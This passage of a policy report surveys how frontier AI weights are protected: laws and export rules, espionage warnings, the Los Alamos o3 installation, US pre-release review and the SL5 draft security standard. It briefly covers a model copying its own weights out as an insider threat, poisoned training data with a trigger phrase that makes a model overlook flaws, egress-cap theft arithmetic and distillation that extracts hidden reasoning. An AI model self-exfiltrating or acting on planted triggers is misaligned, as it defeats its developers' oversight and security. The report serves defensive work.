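| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the models and the hardware that holds them | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
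| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers weight security, and follow it | The state attorney general, who can sue; no routine inspections | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
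| US export rule of January 2025, withdrawn that May | Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to most countries | The Commerce Department | 20 years in prison and $1 million per deliberate violation |
| China's draft export controls of October 2026 | Companies would need a licence to export 23 listed AI technologies, including some models | The commerce ministry | Under existing technology export rules, a fine of up to five times the proceeds, or prosecution |

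The European rules are the most specific. The AI Act requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs the code must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also keep a register of every device and place where it stores weights, encrypt the weights, and run background checks on people with access to them. Governments use similar measures for pathogens and state secrets. If someone copies the weights out, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

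Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the Act in some other way. The code's security duties no longer apply to any model less capable than one the public can already download. The AI Office has been able to fine companies only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how closely it will check compliance.

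California's law, in force since January 2026, works quite differently. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must describe how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible, in vague terms. (Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with such laws.)

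California's duty to report incidents has a larger gap. A developer must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some thefts that had not yet hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought most of the text into line with California's, though New York requires reports within 72 hours.

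The American export rule was the only one of the five to treat weights much like weapons. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and exempted any model weaker than the best open one. It also set security conditions for some overseas data centres that would hold controlled weights. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it too bureaucratic and bad for relations with allies.

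Export controls, like secrecy laws, do little to stop spies. But their security conditions gave the government influence over data centres it could not otherwise inspect, and nothing comparable has replaced those conditions.

China's draft, published on 16 October 2026, would require a licence to deploy restricted models abroad but would let foreigners use them through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China, which has most of the best open-weight models, is thus preparing to keep some weights at home and sell access to them, as American companies do by choice. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

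### Spying on AI companies and the NSA's help

Public warnings about espionage became much blunter in 2026. On 21 July the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 2001 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser in 2017 and 2018, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources from it for years.

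Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the committee that AI could help detect human spies. He also criticised the Trump administration for easing restrictions on selling China advanced chips, which a thief would need to run a stolen model. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that many American states were badly equipped to track Chinese spying.

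At a later hearing of the same committee, Feith proposed a "security compact" between the government and frontier developers. The government would share classified intelligence on attackers, help vet staff and investigate suspicions, and respond quickly to break-ins. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring and suppliers. Feith would attach stronger duties only when a company received secrets or sensitive contracts, because he did not want to turn every promising start-up into a classified contractor. The exchange seems sensible, but it would depend on the government having something useful to share, and Feith did not say who would check that the companies complied.

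The witnesses made a good case that spies have strong reasons to target AI companies, but they described no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Most were former officials who favour a bigger role for the agencies, so their urgency is to be expected, but they may still be right.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, among others, to work with companies on protocols to stop anyone stealing or copying advanced models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also tells agencies to help secure the data centres that run these models. But Defense One notes that the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum computing research.

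The NSA has worked with AI companies for some years. The Washington Times (September 2024) reported that the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which had already enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies, was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI developers. In August 2026, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models", though mainly to test what they can do, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

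In its plainest statement yet, on 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it is helping the companies defend themselves (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) notes that the statement appeared to answer reports that the NSA had pressed companies to pause cryptography research. Those reports gave the NSA an obvious reason to emphasise how much it protects the industry. But the agency is also better placed than almost anyone to know what foreign spies are doing, and its warning fits what the witnesses had told Congress.

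The NSA did not say whether any of these attempts had succeeded, which companies it was helping, or how. Its authority to set security rules covers national security systems, not the ordinary networks of private companies, so it can warn a developer that someone is trying to steal its weights but can't make the developer fix weaknesses in its security.

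## Frontier models inside government: Los Alamos and pre-release review

The government's security rules apply to a company's model once it runs on government computers. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, which installed a copy of an OpenAI model in 2025 and used it for nuclear weapons research.

### Weights in a briefcase

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos shares the machine with the two other American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. That May, people from OpenAI arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

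Venado has no connection to the internet. At first, scientists used o3 there for many kinds of research. In August the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network, as it had planned from the start, so that scientists could also use the model on weapons data. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer simulations to predict whether its old weapons still work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects researchers would study on Venado.

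Most of this security was probably meant to protect the nuclear data, not the weights. Staff could not send questions about warheads to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had to bring the model to them. The same security also helped protect the weights, because armed guards made theft in transit unlikely and a hacker abroad had no direct route to the copy on Venado. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it also encrypted the files.

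A closed network does less to stop insiders, and Los Alamos has had trouble with them since Klaus Fuchs. In the 1990s the scientist Wen Ho Lee copied programs for simulating bombs from the classified network to portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, and no one proved that he had passed any on. In 2006 police investigating a drug case found classified documents on a portable drive that a contractor's employee had taken home. A drive of the same physical size can now hold a two-terabyte model.

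Foreign spies who wanted o3 had an easier target, though, because OpenAI kept its own copies and had been selling access to the model over the internet since April. The armed delivery therefore did not make o3 harder to steal overall, but it was still worth doing because it kept the new copy from becoming the easiest one to steal.

The secret also lost much of its value quickly. In early August 2025, about three months after the briefcases arrived, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. OpenAI said this model nearly matched o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, on the company's main reasoning tests, which put it not far behind the model in the briefcases.

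### The price of isolation

When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, it cut off some scientific projects that had been using the machine. Demand for the model had been overwhelming. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputers, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Partly for this reason, the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

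Isolation also makes it hard to keep a model up to date. Online customers get a new version as soon as the developer releases it, but someone has to bring each version into a closed network, which also needs hardware that can run it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that American agencies had fallen behind by May 2026. The CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing the newest versions of ChatGPT because these needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were in short supply in the classified data centres.

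The White House approved a request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant, and moved $800 million from other budgets in the meantime. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait because companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre for classified work. Staff could use newer models on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. Venado's chips are a generation older than Grace Blackwell, so Los Alamos probably has a similar problem with new models.

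### Up to 30 days before release

Los Alamos brought in a model that the public could already use. Since June 2026, the government has also been asking developers to let it examine their most capable models before release.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a voluntary government review of frontier models. According to The Next Web, in May he rejected a draft that would have required a 90-day review. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how good models are at tasks such as breaking into computers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government "access" to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

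The White House has not published the framework that puts this into practice. Axios' *Scoop* describes it based on accounts from people briefed on meetings with industry.

| | Published order | Unpublished framework, as Axios describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
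| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Excluded |
| Who is involved | The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge |
| Protection during review | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, without details | Limited staff access, high-security storage and detailed access logs |

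The order does not mention weights. A developer could satisfy it by letting officials send questions to a model that stays on the company's machines, and many tests require only that kind of access. The reported requirement for high-security storage suggests that the government might hold some copies, but the requirement could also apply to a copy that the company keeps. No public evidence shows that the framework requires any developer to hand over its weights.

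The classified test may push the government towards asking for the weights, though. If NSA staff put secret test questions to a model on a company's ordinary servers, the company can read the questions. The agency can avoid this by running the model on a classified network, but then someone has to put the weights there, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says officials may ask participating companies about a model's architecture and training data. Written answers would be much smaller than the weights and easier to leak. A government store of every leading developer's next model would be extremely valuable to attackers, and both the NSA and the CIA have lost their own hacking tools. Limiting staff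 access and keeping detailed logs are therefore sensible conditions, since the CIA was lax about both on the network Joshua Schulte stole from.

These conditions protect a developer's model from leaks during the review. The order sets no standard for how the developer guards its own copies the rest of the time, and no one has reported that the framework does. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a model could be a valuable secret for months before any of the conditions applied.

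It is also unclear how voluntary the review is in practice. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. But on 26 June, before the framework was due, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of partners whose details it shared with officials (Reuters, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*, 2026). An official also said that any future model more capable than Mythos would need to go through the government before release (Fortune, 2026).

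In August, officials told executives that the government would review new models for their ability to break into classified systems and to help make biological weapons, although the order does not mention biological weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer that had seen the government restrict Anthropic's models in June would have good reason to volunteer its models for review.

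### Who could use Mythos 5

Axios reported that by April 2026 the NSA was among about 40 organisations with access to an early version of Mythos. This was awkward because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat during a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use the company's models for "any lawful use". In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House chief of staff had authorised the NSA to continue using the model. The contract then under negotiation left out the phrase "any lawful use" and ruled out using the model on Americans' data.

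Soon afterwards the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls. It had learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing the threat.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed controls that required a licence for any foreign national to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed, which it understood to concern Fable 5, found only minor flaws that other public models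 could also find. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Some NSA analysts were also told that they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency could perhaps still use earlier versions under older arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An American official told Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* that this happened because the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weak points, had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected defenders. A rule about foreigners, meant partly to allow time to strengthen government systems, thus seems to have taken the model away from Americans who were testing those systems.

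No one has said publicly where the NSA's Mythos 5 ran. The episode makes most sense if Anthropic, or a cloud company acting for it, controlled the copy. OpenAI could not have switched off o3 on Venado in the same way, because the laboratory has the weights on a machine that OpenAI cannot reach remotely. The laboratory would still have to obey the law and its contract.

Whoever holds the weights can also best see how people use the model. If Anthropic runs a model for an agency, it can in principle check whether the agency is keeping its promise about Americans' data, but if it delivers the weights to a closed network, it mostly has to trust the agency.

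However, the government could decide who used Mythos 5 without holding the weights. In late June it let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had vetted. Export law was enough to keep a model away from people, but an agency that wants to be sure of keeping a model for itself has a stronger reason to hold its own copy.

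### Copies in training and public service

Classified handling was workable for o3 on Venado because the model was finished and ran on one machine that the public did not need to use. The machine's users also worked at laboratories that already handled secrets.

A model in training changes constantly. Researchers adjust the code, add data, save copies of the half-trained weights and restart when chips fail. Training also needs far more hardware than running a finished model. Venado has 2,560 of the chips that do most of its AI calculations, while xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 by 2025.

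A developer could in principle isolate training, since it does not require customer access, but its researchers would face the same kind of disruption as the scientists whose projects lost access to Venado. Los Alamos planned separate machines for secret and open work. A developer could try something similar by running early experiments on ordinary computers and the final training of a flagship model on an isolated one. This would be expensive, and moving code and results between the two would slow the researchers down.

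Copies that serve the public cannot be isolated in this way. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, who reached it over the internet, and classified networks are designed never to connect to the internet. A developer has to protect these copies while they stay online, with measures such as egress limits.

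## The SL5 draft standard: government rules rewritten for AI data centres

A frontier developer can use a new model internally for months before selling access to it. The model does not have to be online during that time, so the developer could isolate it about as strictly as governments isolate their secrets. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft released in March as version 0.1. They try to turn SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, into rules that engineers could build to.

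The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. They thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff.

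The SL5 draft standard assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures aimed specifically at that threat. The likely user is a company close to automating its own AI research. The draft assumes such a company would gain more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because the design has no way to serve the public. A company that still depended on customers would need a second, less protected set of copies for them, and a thief would target those.

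### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the design, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped but can cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the machines.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks. They hold only the weights and the machines that have to read them to train the model, run it, fine-tune it or study its inner workings.

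Suppose a researcher wants to test a new training method. She uses a terminal in a secure office to ask the model to design an experiment. The model runs inside an enclave, and its answer comes out through a narrow channel. She can then run the experiment on confined machines in the outer network, even if no one has reviewed the code. If it works and she wants to try the method on the flagship model, colleagues must test the code and sign it cryptographically before it can enter the enclave. The enclave's chips run only signed code, and no one may write or edit code live inside the enclave.

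These restrictions keep the amount of software near the weights small. IFP, an American think tank, notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, far more than anyone could check for flaws. But the ban on live coding would be hard on engineers who are used to fixing training runs in progress.

Nearly every part of the design adapts a government rule. Many come from a NIST catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, and the draft reprints each one with its additions underneath:

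| Part of the design | Government rule behind it | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | NIST control on network boundaries, which allows outside connections through guarded gateways | No outside connections |
| Weight enclaves | NIST control on isolating parts of a system | Each enclave stays in one building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| Signed code only | NIST controls on approved software and code signatures | Covers all code on the enclave's AI chips; no live coding |
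| Secure buildings | Intelligence Community Directive 705, the SCIF rules | A company official certifies the building |
| Protected cables | National security instruction on cables that carry unencrypted secrets | Covers the enclaves' encrypted traffic too |
| Two encryptors in a row | NSA's "Rule of Two" for guarding secrets with commercial products | Applies to every link between a company's sites |
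| Protected chips | NIST controls on hardware separation, key storage and tampering | The AI chip controls access to its own memory |
| Five staff tiers | Security clearances and the government's SF-86 disclosure form | Private checks replace government investigations |
| Dual authorisation | NIST control on two-person approval | For work on weights, one of the two must be in the top tier |

### Buildings and the links between them

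All the network's hardware and terminals sit in "Red Zones", which follow the construction rules for SCIFs. These zones have no wireless devices, no video calls, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Racks that hold weights also need metal shielding that cuts stray signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection of this kind outside classified sites.

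Full shielding may be more than such large files need, and the draft standard leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. According to the draft, which SCIF rules a company should adopt depends on the threats it is worried about. Soundproof walls, for example, help to keep research ideas secret but do almost nothing for weights, because people can't pass them on in conversation.

The draft departs most from government practice in who approves the building. Under the directive from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, every SCIF needs accreditation before anyone uses it for secrets. The draft gives this job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. This would avoid the long wait for official approval, but an employee whose company has spent heavily on a building is under pressure to pass it. Thiergart and colleagues list among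 their open questions whether such self-certification means much. An inspector from outside both the company and the government might be a reasonable compromise.

Traffic between sites goes through two encryptors, devices that scramble everything on the cable. They come from different suppliers, so if one has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the traffic. However, both would probably use the same government-approved algorithms, so the second device wouldn't help if the mathematics were weak. The cryptography findings of December 2026 made this danger more pressing. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

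### How slow the exit has to be

The draft's last defence against theft is an egress limit at the edge of each enclave. The draft leaves each company to set the limit, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so the time to copy it out is 16 trillion divided by the link's speed in bits per second. For the middle row, suppose a public service sends a million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, which is 4 million bytes, or 32 megabits, a second.

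| Outgoing link | Speed | Full 2 TB file | File rounded to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped data centre link | 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Public service, a million tokens a second | 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 35 hours |
| Capped link for internal use | 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A link of one megabit per second is enough for a lot of internal work. It carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 4,000 people reading continuously. But it supports only about 310 AI agents if each sends out 100 tokens a second. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, which could raise the number to 3,100 agents if reasoning made up nine tenths of the output. It also suggests having the flagship model send out only a plan, which weaker models outside the enclave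 then carry out.

A public service can't use such a tight cap, because the cap has to be at least as high as the legitimate traffic. Spreading the customers over 20 sites would reduce each site's cap to 1.6 megabits per second, so stealing the whole file from one site would take 116 days. But every site holds the same file, so a thief with access to all 20 could take a different twentieth from each and still finish in under six days.

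In practice a thief could not use the whole link without cutting off customers. A thief who hid in 5 per cent of the public service's traffic would also need about 116 days. That estimate assumes someone would notice if the thief took more, whereas the internal cap works even if no one is watching. A file stolen from an enclave has also only reached the outer network, and must still cross the air gap to get out.

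Whether 185 days is long enough depends on how fast AI models improve. If open models take a year to catch up, a thief who finishes after six months still gets something valuable, and one who rounds the weights gets most of that value in under seven weeks. A cautious company might therefore want a cap well below a megabit per second. The method also fails for small models, as the draft acknowledges, because a thief could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in less than two days at a megabit per second.

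### Chips that distrust their own computers

An AI chip normally sits in an ordinary computer, the host, which feeds it data and can read its memory. A hacker who controls the host can therefore usually read the weights. The draft would have the chip control the host's access to its memory instead. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them and start calculating only after shutting the host out. It would encrypt the results before letting the host back in. Data passing between chips would also stay encrypted.

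Each chip also has a secret key, installed at the factory, that it can use to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software. Another machine can require this proof before sending the weights. If someone tries to open the chip, it should detect the attempt and perhaps erase its data.

Current chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate its memory, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. An attacker might also get around signature checks by combining approved operations, each harmless alone, to copy data out. To prevent this, engineers could have the chip enforce an approved order of operations, as researchers have shown in a design for Huawei's Ascend chips. They could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and check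 that these can't leak anything, even in combination. The second approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

Chip makers have to include most of these protections before they finalise a design for production, so a company that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to start negotiating years ahead. The draft standard leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time.

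In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 industry and government experts ranked hardware protection for weights and other components in use fourth in importance, and a special tamper-proof module for weights eighth. These rankings somewhat support the draft's emphasis on chips, though several people contributed to both documents.

### Vetting without the state's powers

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians who handle weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a version of the government's disclosure form that the company checks against sources it may lawfully use. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the bottom and every 13 at the top. Obligations rise in the same way:

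- SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs
- SenL-4 staff also give notice of travel
- SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave

Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a security clearance, but they doubt that it would be enough against the assumed attacker. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency. Privacy and background-check laws in California, where several frontier developers are based, may also limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. Dual authorisation makes up for some of the weakness, because a spy who passes the checks still needs a second person to approve any action on the weights.

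Government clearances are slow and would exclude many of the industry's foreign engineers. As a compromise, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI companies adapt "technology control plans", which firms handling export-controlled technology in other industries have long used to control what foreign employees can access. Such a plan would let a company keep its foreign researchers, but would give it no new way to find out whether a foreign government was paying or threatening any of them.

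One of the draft's staff rules looks unworkable as written. Only SenL-5 staff may be in a Red Zone without a SenL-5 escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher who only wants to ask the model a question would need either the same clearance as a weight custodian or a custodian escorting her while she works. A later version will presumably need a lower requirement for offices than for enclaves.

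Escorts would be a burden in the data centres too. Hardware there fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A custodian would have to watch each repair that needs an outside technician.

### Poisoned data and links between sites

An isolated network still has to take in data, and some of it may come from the attacker. Someone might, for example, plant text on public websites that trains a model to behave normally until a trigger phrase appears. If the company later used the model to check its security software, the trigger could make it overlook a flaw. Guo and Tomlinson also mention a malicious component that reached users of PyTorch, a popular AI software library, in December 2022.

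Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. If a company collects 10 billion documents and the software flags one in 10,000, reviewers face a million documents. The draft allows them to check a sample instead of every flagged document. It says that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that a real solution needs research breakthroughs that may not come.

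Training one model across several sites is the other large unsolved problem. Each site calculates adjustments to the weights, and the sites exchange their results. Every weight has its own adjustment, so an uncompressed exchange for a trillion-weight model is about the size of the model. A cap that delays a thief for 185 days would delay each such exchange about as long.

Developers increasingly want to train this way because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre so they can work on the same model almost in real time, and warn that attackers could intercept such links. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI's o3 travelled to Los Alamos.

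The authors speculate that, for some kinds of training, sites could exchange results by courier once a day, though standard methods need far more frequent exchanges. They also want to know whether enough encryptors could make a long cable safe against a state. If so, a later version might relax the rule. If not, a company that wanted SL5 might have to train its best model at one very large site.

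### Prototypes and a federal draft

The task force is making mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page recruiting researchers. It also plans another version of the standard and is working with NIST and the companies on voluntary standards. As of early December 2026, version 0.1 is the only published version, and no frontier developer has announced plans to adopt it. Anthropic seems unlikely to adopt it early, given its doubts about isolated networks.

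Federal interest is growing, though. NIST organised a workshop on AI data centre security in July 2026. Its agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF rules to AI data centres. A few days later NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis for comment. The analysis mentions that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data moves in and out, much like the draft's proposed egress cap. But it covers only the computing systems, leaving buildings, staff and suppliers to other work, and private companies don't have to follow it.

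### Whether state-proof security is worth attempting

Many people in the industry doubt that any of this is worth the trouble. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes two versions of this doubt in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Some people think no one can keep the most capable states out, and others think it might be possible but would slow research too much. Brundage takes both views seriously but rejects them.

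Many past attacks support the first view. An attacker has to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Chinese hackers stole millions of clearance applications from the US government. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet, a program that reportedly cost about a billion dollars, to cross an air gap and sabotage centrifuges at Natanz, a heavily protected Iranian enrichment plant.

Brundage's main reply is that weights are unusually well suited to defence. They are very large, and almost no one who uses a model needs direct access to them, so engineers can build data centres that let the model's answers out but not its weights. He has yet to see an argument that this is impossible. The size of the weights also weakens the comparison with Natanz, because the attackers there only had to get a small program in, while a thief would have to get terabytes out. But this reply doesn't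 address sabotage, which Thiergart expects to become more tempting than theft if China and the United States draw level in AI.

He also points out that no terrorist has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and that companies routinely protect the master keys that secure web traffic, some of which would be worth billions to a thief. These examples show that strong security can coexist with regular use, but warheads and keys are easier to lock away than weights.

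The second view, that security is too burdensome, is harder to answer. In early 2025, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A measure that halved a company's speed, or annoyed its researchers into leaving, would be untenable.

He would therefore limit the strictest protection to the weights of a few models and give up on keeping most research ideas secret, because people can carry those in their heads. RAND also found such insights far harder to contain than weights. Governments could pay for shared research and publish worked examples of secure systems, so that each company would not have to invent its own. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes the more ambitious step of a national effort to reach that level.

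Brundage's argument supports some parts of the draft much better than others. Enclaves, egress caps, protected chips and dual authorisation guard the weights directly, and most researchers could carry on working with them in place. The air gap around the whole research network, the screening of all incoming data and the Red Zone offices also protect research secrets and guard against sabotage, but they would cause most of the disruption. A company could adopt the first group of measures without the second and get much of the protection against theft, though it probably wouldn't reach SL5.

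He also sets a lower bar than SL5, requiring only that stealing a model cost much more than training an equivalent one. That might deter a state with plenty of chips and good engineers, but not one that can't get enough chips to train its own model.

No one has published a measurement of how much an SL5 network would slow researchers down, so neither side can show that it is right. The task force lists this among its research topics, and its prototypes could provide the first real evidence, though they may come late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where the project began, predicts that without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart thinks that no design could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, and that strong security would mainly provide more time.

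## How AI capability spreads without stolen weights

Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, rivals could still match the model by training their own on its answers, learning the methods used to build it, or waiting for someone to publish an equally good open-weight model. Some critics conclude that securing the weights achieves little. Whether they are right depends on how much of a model's ability rivals can gain in these ways, and how long it takes.

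### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a company sends a large set of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model against its terms of use.

The most valuable answers for training a student model include the reasoning a model writes out before its conclusion. The student can learn the method from worked solutions, rather than mostly learning facts from bare answers. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, treats attempts to extract it as one of the most urgent forms of distillation.

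Egress limits can't prevent distillation, because it uses the answers that the developer sells. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer might well exceed. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, the whole collection would take up 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of a two-terabyte weight file.

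The student learns only what the questions bring out. A company still has to train a capable model first, which takes chips and data. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. A company can distil only a model it can question. If a developer uses a new model internally for months before release, a thief on its network could take the weights during that time, but an outside company could not distil the model until its release.

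Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, suggests how uneven the results can be. It came first in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But it scored only about 39 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The US government's centre for testing AI (CAISI, 2026) and its British counterpart found that it performed well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

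The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a model trained on their outputs would miss those answers. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may also have had fewer chips or cared less about these skills.

### The September 2026 warning

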